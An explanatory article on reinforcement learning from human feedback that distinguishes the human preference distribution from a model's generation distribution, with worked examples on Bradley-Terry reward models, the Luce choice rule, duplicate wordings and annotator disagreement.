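# The preference distribution and the generation distribution in reinforcement learning from human feedback

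## What are the two distributions, and why are they easily confused?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Developers show annotators several responses to the same request, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind of response more often. OpenAI's InstructGPT models established the basic method in 2022. Developers still use it, though by 2026 it is one stage in a longer training process.

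Any account of RLHF involves two probability distributions over all the responses that a model might give to a request. For each response, the *preference distribution* gives the probability that people would rate it best, and the *generation distribution* gives the probability that the model produces it. A response that people like very much may be one that the model almost never produces, because the first distribution describes people and the second describes software. Training links the two but does not generally make them equal. The literature often uses the same words for both, and sometimes the same letters.

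### How RLHF works

A *prompt*, written x, is the text that a user gives the model, and a *response*, written y, is the text that comes back. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on RLHF, describes a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a response made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

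π(y|x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

If every token in a hundred-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the language model as a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each available action a probability. In RLHF, the action is the entire response.

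Training usually starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, a model that developers have already tuned on written examples of good answers. Developers sample responses from it and ask people to compare them. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, each labeled with the response that won. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had asked for absolute scores instead, but people found it hard to give consistent ones.

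Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score r(x,y). Training moves the scores until the gap between two of them matches, as nearly as possible, the log odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

This formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a score means nothing by itself. For example, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

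In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise [average of r(x,y) over responses drawn from π] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the penalty is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Because of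 the penalty, the best policy under this objective depends on π_ref as well as on the reward.

Training recipes have become more complex since then. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes current recipes that combine preference training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of these recipes end by merging several specialist models into one. The definitions of the two distributions don't depend on how many other stages a recipe has.

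### How to measure each distribution

The symbol for the preference distribution is p*(y|x). Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call it an annotator's "implicit preference distribution". It is implicit because nobody observes it directly. It rests on a hypothesis about how people choose, the *Luce choice rule*: every response carries a positive weight, and a person picks each response with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on offer. If exp(r(x,y)) is the weight, then

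p*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / [sum of exp(r(x,y′)) over all responses y′]

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for the preference distribution.

Measuring p* requires asking people to choose between responses. With a handful of candidates, researchers can show all of them to many people and count how often each one wins. Ziegler and colleagues did something close to this when they had annotators pick the best of four continuations or summaries. The full set of possible responses to a prompt is far too large to show anyone, so researchers infer p* from choices among a few responses at a time. The accuracy of that inference depends on the rule they assume for how people choose.

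Measuring π(y|x) requires no people. One can estimate it by sending the model the same prompt a thousand times and counting the outputs, or calculate a response's exact probability by multiplying its token probabilities. The same network has different generation distributions under different sampling settings. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sampled at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

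Annotators' labels measure the *pairwise preference probability*, the chance that people choose y₁ over y₂ when they see the two together, rather than either distribution directly. Each pair of responses has its own such probability, which covers only the two outcomes of that comparison. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly models the label as a Bernoulli variable, a weighted coin toss. Winning one comparison shows little about a response's place among all possible responses. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any absolute sense. The Luce rule expresses the pairwise probability in terms of p* as p*(y₁|x) / [p*(y₁|x) + p*(y₂|x)].

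### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with the following probabilities.

| Response | Preference distribution p* | Reference policy π_ref | Reward r, with C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

If 1,000 people see all three responses, about 500 choose A as the best. If someone sends the prompt to the reference model 1,000 times, about 100 of the outputs are A and about 600 are C. The response that people choose most often is the one that the model generates least often, and vice versa. Response B has 0.3 in both columns by coincidence. One 0.3 is how often people choose B, and the other is how often the model generates it.

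The Luce rule turns the p* column into pairwise probabilities:

- A over B: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625
- A over C: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714
- B over C: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

These three numbers can add up to 1.94 because each comes from a different pair. Only the two probabilities within a pair must add up to one, so if A beats C with probability 0.714, C beats A with probability 0.286. The 0.714 is higher than A's 0.5 in the preference distribution because here A only has to beat C.

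The reward column holds the same information on another scale. The gap of 0.51 between A and B is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.3, and any other scores with the same gaps would work equally well. These calculations don't use the π_ref column, and nobody could work out from people's preferences alone that the model generates C six times in ten.

### Where the confusion comes from

The two distributions are easily confused partly because they look alike on paper. Both assign non-negative numbers to the same responses, both sum to one, and an author can reasonably write either as p(y|x). Both can also take the softmax form, in which each option's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials. p* is computed this way from the reward model's scores, and a language model uses the same formula to compute next-token probabilities from its own internal scores.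 Any distribution with positive probabilities has a softmax form, since the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as the scores. Applying the Luce rule to π_ref for A against B gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. This resembles a preference probability but doesn't describe annotators' choices, since people choose A over B with probability 0.625.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Rafailov and colleagues, in a now-standard statement of the RLHF set-up, use "human preference distribution p*" for the pairwise probability, as does *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025). Dumoulin and colleagues use nearly the same name and the same symbol for the distribution over responses. A reader of these papers may mistake 0.625 and 0.5 for conflicting estimates of the same quantity. Dumoulin and colleagues also write x for a response and y for the annotator's verdict, so their p*(x) corresponds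 to p*(y|x) elsewhere.

The phrase "the model's preferences" is also ambiguous. Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% while a language model "might express" a preference of 90% to 10%. The model's percentages can only record how often it generates each answer, whereas the people's record choices. The phrase could also refer to the reward model, whose scores estimate what people choose. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled nine open-weight models repeatedly on choices about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers stabilized quickly, but these answers differed widely between models. The study measured generation distributions on the subject of preferences. Because these distributions differ, they cannot all match the choices of any one group of travellers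 or diners, and checking whether any of them does would require asking the people themselves.

Some theoretical work deliberately merges the two distributions. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2024) starts from an "idealized human text distribution", which gives the probability of each response from an imagined person whose behaviour agrees perfectly with collective human preferences. It derives the human reward function from this distribution through the softmax formula, then uses the same distribution as the language model's target. What the imagined person would say and what people prefer therefore coincide by definition. This is a legitimate modelling choice and simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes an answer to the question of how often a model should produce each response.

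Real people, unlike the imagined person, may prefer one kind of response and write another. Someone may want an assistant to be patient and thorough, yet answer the same question in one careless line. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the two are related. They tuned a model on human-written answers and scored each response by how much more likely it was under the tuned model than under the original. In essentially every held-out pair of a human and a model answer, the human answer scored higher. On three datasets of human preference labels, however, the higher-scoring response was only slightly more likely to be the preferred one, and among responses of similar length the relationship fell to chance or reversed. The scores depend on a single base model, so the result may not hold for every kind of text, but it gives good reason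 to treat what people write as a distribution separate from both p* and π.

The names in use therefore need translating from paper to paper:

| Work | Term | What it denotes |
|---|---|---|
| Dumoulin and colleagues | implicit preference distribution, p* | how likely an annotator is to favour each response |
| Rafailov and colleagues | human preference distribution, p* | the chance that one response beats another in a pair |
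| Huang and Diggans | LLM-generated preference distribution | how often a model generates each answer |
| Qiu and colleagues | idealized human text distribution, p_H | human preference and the target for the model, by definition the same |
| Yuan and colleagues | human response distribution, p_H | how often people themselves write each response |

### Who does the rating

The definition of p* does not settle whether its probabilities describe one annotator or a population. If people rate A best with probability 0.5, a single annotator asked repeatedly might choose A half the time, because the responses are close and judgement is noisy. Alternatively, half of a population might always choose A and the other half never. Dumoulin and colleagues define p* for one annotator, whereas *Explicit Preference Optimization* refers to a population of evaluators. Xiao and colleagues also mean shares of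 a population in their example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 matters a great deal to the chain, and the split does not reflect any one customer's hesitation.

The rate at which annotators agree doesn't show whether their disagreements come from noise or from real differences of opinion. If every annotator chooses A over B with probability 0.625, independently each time, two annotators agree about 53% of the time (0.625² + 0.375²). Two randomly drawn annotators agree equally often if 62.5% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is consistent with noise, real differences of opinion, or a mixture. Ziegler and colleagues found that they themselves agreed on only about 60% of four-way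 choices, where guessing would give 25%, even though they understood the task in much the same way. That suggests a good deal of noise, at least when the responses are similar. Asking the same person the same question twice would be a more direct test, although Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, points out that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how a comparison is framed. He lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

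The two readings give the same p* when people see all three responses at once, but they can give different choice probabilities when people see pairs. If each person has a fixed ranking, the half who put A first choose A over B, the 30% who put B first choose B, and the 20% who put C first could choose either. The probability that A beats B then lies anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and the Luce rule's 0.625 is only one possibility in that range. Dumoulin and colleagues draw the same contrast with coffee, where one drinker who enjoys it both iced and hot makes different pairwise choices from two drinkers who each enjoy only one.

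Whichever reading applies, p* depends on who the labelers are and what instructions they follow. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. They told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when judging responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore have rated A best among three responses under one set of instructions and C best under the other.

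## How does a reward model come to encode the preference distribution?

Annotators compare only a few responses at a time, yet p* covers every response that a model could give. Dumoulin and colleagues proved that ordinary reward-model training can still recover p* from these comparisons. Under certain conditions, a reward model that fits pairwise choices as well as possible has exp(r(x,y)) proportional to p*(y|x), so each score is the logarithm of the response's probability under p*, plus a constant. This result follows from the way people are assumed to choose and from the loss that developers already minimise, so developers don't have to design the training to estimate p*.

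### The Luce choice rule

The assumption about people comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. In the earlier example, people rate response A best five times for every three times they rate B best. If C is removed, the axiom requires those odds to stay at 5 to 3. Of the 200 people in 1,000 who would have chosen C, 125 must therefore move to A and 75 to B, for totals of 625 and 375.

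Luce derived the ratio form of the rule, in which each option is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, as Theorem 3 of his 1959 monograph. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, points out that real choice data almost always include options that nobody picks. The ratio form can't give these options zero probability, since every weight is positive. A reward model has the same limitation, because even if it gives gibberish a very low score r, the weight exp(r) is still above zero.

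*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes two classic tests of whether choices follow the rule. The first checks the axiom itself and requires data on every possible menu of options. The second checks a product rule that Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965. For pairs, the product rule requires the odds around any loop of three options to multiply to one. In the example, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 5/3, 3/2 and 2/5, and their product is one. This property allows a single score per response to reproduce the choice probability for every pair. Most experiments and surveys cannot collect all the data these tests need, and a prompt has too many possible responses for a full test, so developers assume the rule and, at most, check how well its predictions fit.

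### From pairwise labels to p*

Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues assumes that annotators choose between pairs of responses by the Luce rule. The reward model predicts their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the same rule with exp(r) in place of p*. A flexible enough model can therefore predict every choice probability exactly.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If people choose A over B with probability 0.625 and the model predicts m, the average loss on that pair is

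−0.625 × log m − 0.375 × log(1 − m)

A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, and an overconfident 0.9 gives 0.929. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.662 at m = 0.625. No model can remove this remaining loss, because it comes from the annotators' unpredictability. Any loss above it equals the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero only when they match.

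The full loss averages over all the pairs that developers might sample. The excess on each pair is never negative, so the average excess can only be zero if the model is right about every pair. The scores r = log p* achieve this, but they are not the only ones that do. To find the rest, note that a correct prediction for a pair means correct odds:

exp(r(y₁)) / exp(r(y₂)) = p*(y₁) / p*(y₂)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

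log p*(y₁) − r(y₁) = log p*(y₂) − r(y₂)

The left side depends only on y₁ and the right side only on y₂, but the two are equal for every pair, so log p* − r must be the same constant, C, for every response. Therefore r = log p* − C, and exp(r) is proportional to p*.

The scores in the example were 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. Dividing each by 5 gives back the preference distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

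Counting wins would give a different answer. If annotators see each of the three pairs equally often, A accounts for about 45% of all wins, B for 32% and C for 23%. This is flatter than p*, because C still wins a fair number of its comparisons. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) proves that, for continuous quantities, the distribution of winners is a flattened version of the target. The amount of flattening varies from place to place, so no single correction factor recovers the target exactly.

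### The unknown constant and the normalising sum

Pairwise labels contain no information about the constant C, because adding a constant to both scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Bradley-Terry formula by the same factor. Dumoulin and colleagues leave the prompt out of their notation, so their theorem has one constant. With prompts included, each prompt has its own constant, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore give 4 to a poor answer about tax law and 1 to an excellent poem without contradicting any label.

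The constant C for a prompt x is −log Z(x), where Z(x) is the *normalising sum*, the total of exp(r(x,y)) over every possible response y. Dividing exp(r(x,y)) by Z(x) gives p*. In the three-response example, the sum is 5. Dumoulin and colleagues ran a language experiment with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sequences of up to 50 tokens, which allows roughly 7 × 10²²³ sequences, too many for any computer to score.

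Leaving out implausible strings isn't safe either. Even if each nonsense string had only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a good answer, there are so many of them that their combined weight would be more than 10¹²³ times the good answer's. The scores of such strings are also little more than guesses, since annotators almost never see any.

A language model avoids this sum because it normalises one token at a time, over 30,000 options rather than 10²²³. The probabilities of whole responses then add up to one, and anyone can generate a response by drawing its tokens in order. A reward model usually can't generate responses this way. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, replaced a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. The resulting model can score a finished response, and we can calculate from its scores that people are 2.5 times as likely to rate A best as C, because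 Z(x) cancels in the ratio. But it has no next-token probabilities from which to generate A.

Dumoulin and colleagues remove the unknown constant C by using the logarithm of a language model's generation probability as the reward. Since π and p* both sum to one, C must be zero, and the loss is minimized exactly when π = p*.

### People as part of a sampler

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) is a long-established way to draw samples from a distribution p without knowing its normalising sum. At each step, it proposes a random replacement for the current item and either accepts or rejects it. One standard version, the Barker rule, accepts the replacement with probability p(new) / [p(new) + p(current)]. After many steps, the share of time the chain spends on each item approaches its probability under p.

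To see why this works, suppose the chain is at response A half the time and at response C a fifth of the time, and that it proposes C from A as often as A from C. Moves from A to C then occur at a rate proportional to 0.5 × 0.286, and moves from C to A at a rate proportional to 0.2 × 0.714. Both products are 0.143, so the moves balance and leave both shares unchanged.

The Barker rule and the Luce choice rule are the same formula. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, realized that a person can therefore carry out the acceptance step by choosing between the current item and the proposed one. The person's choices become samples from a distribution in their mind, and nobody has to write that distribution down as numbers.

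They tested the idea on distributions they had taught people. Participants learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, whose heights were uniform. Different groups learned bell curves with different means and spreads. Participants then saw pairs of fish and chose the one from the farm, although the algorithm had generated both. The sample means matched the trained means well. The spreads differed between groups in the right direction but tended to be too wide. The analysis excluded ten of the 50 recruits, eight of whom had chains that hadn't converged, so the method looks somewhat more reliable than it would with everyone included.

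Sanborn and Griffiths then applied the method to categories people already knew from everyday life, using stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. One participant's choices fell into separate regions for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, and the average figure in each region resembled the right animal. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) describes the method more fully. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to databases of texts and images.

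These experiments measured what people believe about a category, not what they like. "Which fish came from the farm?" is a different question from "Which answer is better?", even if the same formula describes both choices. Dumoulin and colleagues borrow the idea of an implicit distribution from this work and apply it to preferences. The fish experiment is good evidence that choices can reveal such a distribution when the items differ in one visible respect, but it is much weaker evidence about how people choose between two long answers.

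Sanborn and Griffiths also allowed for people who choose more consistently than the Luce rule predicts. Their extended rule raises each probability to a power γ before the comparison, so the sampler recovers p only up to that unknown power. If someone's beliefs about A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ were 2, the samples would come out at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which preserves the order but not the proportions. Mikkola and colleagues face a form of the same problem, because recovering a belief exactly requires knowing the amount and kind of noise in people's choices. The problem is milder for p* because p* is defined by the choices themselves. If people would pick A 66% of the time, its preference probability is 0.66, whatever they believe.

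### What the theorem requires

Theorem 1 assumes that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared. For a finite set of responses, it is enough for a chain of comparisons to connect every pair. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If nobody compares C with anything, every score for C fits the data equally well. Showing some pairs more often than others doesn't move the minimum if the theorem's other conditions hold, but it can if they don't.

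The labels also have to come from people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analysed data sets in which the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Developers can build such data without annotators by having a strong model write every "preferred" response and a weak model every "rejected" one. Training a reward model on this data with the same Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward r equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's generation probability to the weak model's. Suppose the strong model generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak model with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The values of exp(r) are then in the ratio 5 to 1 to 1/3. Normalising them gives A a share of 79%, which looks like a preference probability even though nobody has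 expressed a preference.

When people supply the labels, their choices must follow the Luce rule, and whether they do is "essentially an empirical question", according to Dumoulin and colleagues. Nagpal (2025) shows in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that if each choice reflects a utility that varies from one judgement to the next, the rule's extension to full rankings is equivalent to the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. One of any two responses must then be at least as likely as the other to exceed every level of utility. An answer that half of readers love and half hate, compared with one that everybody finds acceptable, would break this condition. Later work examines how much damage such violations do.

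Finally, the theorem describes the global minimum of the loss with unlimited data, but real training has a finite sample and an optimiser that may stop short of the minimum. Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in a simulation whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With 128 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were wrong by 6.9 percentage points on average. With 131,072 comparisons, the error was still 2.8 points. When they altered the simulated choices so that no set of scores could fit them, the error at the larger sample size was 6.6 points. More data brought the scores closer to the best available fit, but in the altered simulation even that fit differed from the true preferences.

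### From one dimension to language

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the theorem in a setting where they could see the whole distribution. Each "response" was a number between −10 and 10, and a simulated annotator had a preference distribution with two peaks. The peak at −2.5 held 40% of the probability, and the other, at 2.5, was four times as wide and held 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers uniformly at random and had the simulated annotator choose one number from each pair by the Luce rule. They then trained a small neural network, with four layers of 64 units, on the choices.

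The network was trained only on which number won each comparison, not on the two-peaked curve itself. Its scores still reproduced the logarithm of the curve, up to an added constant, as the theorem predicts. Because there was only one dimension, the researchers could approximate the normalising sum numerically, and after they divided by it, the learned curve nearly matched the original.

When a preference distribution covers a continuous quantity, a pairwise choice depends on the distribution's height at the two points, not on how much probability surrounds them. The narrow peak at −2.5 is about 2.7 times as high as the wide one at 2.5, so the annotator chooses −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time, even though most of the probability lies around 2.5.

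The simulated annotator was built to follow the Luce rule. The experiment confirms that a network can find the right answer with enough data, but it does not test whether people follow the rule too. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that 32,768 comparisons is a lot for a one-dimensional problem.

More dimensions make the task harder. Mikkola and colleagues recovered simulated beliefs in two to 16 dimensions, using 1,000 comparisons per dimension and a more elaborate method based on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. On one two-dimensional shape, their method cut the error of the previous best method by 73%. On a 16-dimensional bell curve, it cut the error by only 9%. Above four dimensions, they also drew candidates from around the centre of the target rather than uniformly. Otherwise, most comparisons would have paired points that the simulated expert considered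 very unlikely, which reveals little about the shape of the peaks. In a real application, researchers may not know where the target's centre is.

The shortage of comparisons is far worse for language. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on another 2¹⁵ comparisons, a tiny number relative to the 10²²³ possible sequences, and it still shifted towards the kind of text that the simulated annotators preferred. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Sensible text may occupy a small and orderly part of all possible strings, which a pretrained model can already find, so training needs far fewer comparisons than the number of sequences suggests. Alternatively, the reward may be a poor estimate of p* but still good enough to push a model in the right direction.

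They did not test which explanation is right. If the second is, successful RLHF is no evidence that exp(r) is close to proportional to p*. The usual measure of a reward model's quality, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, can't show this either. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference data sets and tested them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The models ranked between 74% and 82% of the test pairs correctly, as judged by a stronger reward model rather than by people. Doubling every score would leave those percentages unchanged, but in the three-response example it would raise A's estimated preference probability from 0.5 to 0.66.

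## When do pairwise comparisons misreport which response people would rate best?

Theorem 1's guarantee that pairwise choices reveal p* holds only if people choose by the Luce rule. Real choices can depart from the rule because many possible responses are nearly identical, and because annotators want different things. In either case, a reward model may predict every comparison correctly and still be wrong about which response people would pick from the full set.

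### A test with a duplicate

Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options are the same on every menu, is also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Adding a duplicate to the menu is a simple way to test it. In the earlier example, 50% of people rate A best, 30% B and 20% C. Suppose we add A′, a paraphrase of A that readers like exactly as much. The people who want A now split between A and A′, and everyone else chooses as before.

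| Response | Share of people choosing it from all four | Share under a model fitted to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 33% |
| A′ | 25% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 13% |

The odds of A over B were 5 to 3 and are now 5 to 6, so IIA fails. A reward model trained on pairs can't learn this change, because A and A′ tie when annotators compare them, and each beats B and C as often as A did before. The fitted weights are therefore 5, 5, 3 and 2. The two wordings of A get 10 of the 15 units, or 67%, although the people who want A are still 50% of the population.

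More wordings make the error larger. With ten equivalent versions of A, the fitted model gives them a combined 91%. With one version of A and a hundred of C, it gives C a combined 96%, although only one person in five wants C. Only these totals are wrong. The comparisons between different ideas remain correct, since any version of A still beats any version of C by 5 to 2.

In the four-way vote, B becomes the response that the most people rate best, even though half the population wants what A and A′ both offer. Asking which exact wording people would rate best is therefore less useful than it sounds, and p* is easier to interpret if equivalent wordings count as one response.

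Xu, Dong and colleagues argue in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) that preferences over text can't satisfy IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. They show that this skews *inclusive learning*, which trains the model to generate responses in proportion to the fitted p*. In their example, 60% of people want one idea, which has ten possible wordings, and 40% want another. If the second idea also has ten wordings, the trained model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has N wordings, the model expresses the first with probability 15/(15 + N), which is 13% when N is 100. They expect this to favour long answers in practice, since an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten.

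### Menus of more than two responses

Standard RLHF optimizes for high-reward responses and doesn't add up the probabilities of equivalent wordings, so inflated totals affect it less. But it can rank ideas in the wrong order when annotators choose from more than two responses at once. If developers fit the Luce rule to the four-way vote in the table, the fitted model gets both the order and the totals of the two ideas wrong. It gives B a higher reward than A because B's supporters have only one response to vote for.

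Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens for a population with two types of people, each wanting a different kind of message. Suppose the model produces the more popular kind 80% of the time. When people choose from menus of four responses, the fitted reward is higher for the unpopular kind unless more than 66% of people want the popular one. With pairs, the threshold is 50%, so the majority's choice always gets the higher reward. If the model writes popular responses more often, the threshold for menus of four rises, because the majority's votes are split among more responses.

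The effect also appeared with real language models, although with only one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, looking for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs, with one answer from each system, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each menu held one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

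Breaking larger menus into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their rankings, may avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar conversion but warn that it may have other flaws. No conversion to pairs can remove disagreement among the annotators.

### Two kinds of coffee drinker

Suppose half of a population likes hot coffee, half likes iced coffee, and everyone finds lukewarm coffee tolerable. The first half gives hot, lukewarm and iced coffee weights of 100, 20 and 1. The other half gives them weights of 1, 20 and 100. Each person follows the Luce rule exactly.

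If everyone chooses from all three, a hot-coffee drinker picks hot with probability 100/121, or 83%, and lukewarm with probability 20/121, or 17%. An iced-coffee drinker also picks lukewarm 17% of the time. Lukewarm therefore gets 17% of the vote, and hot and iced get 42% each.

Lukewarm does much better in pairwise comparisons. Hot-coffee drinkers choose it over hot 20/120, or 17%, of the time, and iced-coffee drinkers choose it over hot 20/21, or 95%, of the time. The average is 56%. By symmetry, lukewarm also beats iced 56% of the time, while hot and iced each win half of their comparisons with each other.

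A reward model that assumes a single annotator must fit these results with three weights. If hot and iced each have a weight of 1, lukewarm must have a weight of 1.27, since 1.27/2.27 is 56%. Lukewarm's share of the total is then 1.27/3.27, or 39%.

| Drink | Share who rate it best | Average win rate in pairs | Share under the single-annotator fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 42% | 47% | 31% |
| Lukewarm | 17% | 56% | 39% |
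| Iced | 42% | 47% | 31% |

Lukewarm coffee wins the pairwise comparisons because it is everyone's second choice, even though it is the least popular first choice. Second choices don't count when people vote for the best drink. But when people compare lukewarm with hot, half of them are iced-coffee drinkers, who choose lukewarm mainly to avoid hot.

The pairwise data can't reveal the mistake. The fitted weights reproduce all three win rates exactly, and the odds around the loop of three drinks (1.27, 1 and 1/1.27) multiply to one, so the data satisfy the product rule. Collecting more pairs from anonymous annotators wouldn't help. Asking some people to choose from all three drinks would reveal the mistake, because they would choose lukewarm 17% of the time instead of the predicted 39%.

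Someone who had to serve everybody the same drink could still reasonably choose lukewarm. If we measure how much a person likes a drink by the logarithm of its weight, as reward models do, lukewarm averages 3.0 across the population and the other two average 2.3. But the 39% shouldn't be read as the share of people who would rate lukewarm best.

### The same failure in trained models

Dumoulin and colleagues call this kind of error *annotator misspecification*, meaning that the model assumes the labels were chosen in a different way than they actually were. They demonstrated it by changing one detail of their earlier one-dimensional experiment. The preference distribution still had peaks at −2.5 and 2.5, but one peak now represented a simulated annotator who liked iced coffee and the other an annotator who liked hot coffee. For each pair of temperatures, they picked one annotator at random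 to choose between them and did not record which annotator had chosen.

This time, the trained model put its probability between the peaks, on lukewarm coffee that neither annotator enjoyed, and missed the temperatures each liked best. For many pairs of temperatures, the annotators had strong and opposite preferences that nearly cancelled out, so the combined choice probability was close to 0.5. Under a single-annotator model, a probability near 0.5 means indifference.

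They then repeated the test with text from the One Billion Word benchmark, a large collection of English sentences. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens to simulate an annotator who prefers short sentences, and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens to simulate one who prefers long sentences. A third model, trained on sentences of many lengths, generated the pairs for the simulated annotators to judge.

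Under the plain Luce rule, the annotator who prefers long sentences would have chosen a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. This is because there are so many possible long sentences that each one has a tiny probability, even under a model that generates almost nothing else. Adjusting each sentence's probability for its length reduced the figure to 5%.

When one of the two annotators was chosen at random to judge each pair, the trained model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. A control experiment replaced the two annotators with one whose preference distribution was the average of theirs. This annotator liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the model trained on its choices learned to write both short and long sentences. The averaged distribution was the same in both conditions, so the results differed because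 of whether one annotator liked both lengths or two annotators liked one each.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur with ordinary sentences as well as in a single dimension. But these annotators were simulated and had sharply opposed tastes, so we can't infer how often real annotators produce such a clear failure.

### Borda count

A general result explains why compromise options do so well. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They prove that when all pairs appear equally often in the comparisons, a single-score reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. The Borda count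 in voting theory is slightly different. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it.

Borda count can also overturn a majority. Suppose that 55% of people rank three designs in the order blue, red, green, and 45% rank them red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's first choice and wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other designs. Red wins only 45% of its comparisons with blue but all of its comparisons with green, so its average win rate is 72.5%. The reward model therefore gives red the highest score, although blue would have scored highest if green had not been among the options.

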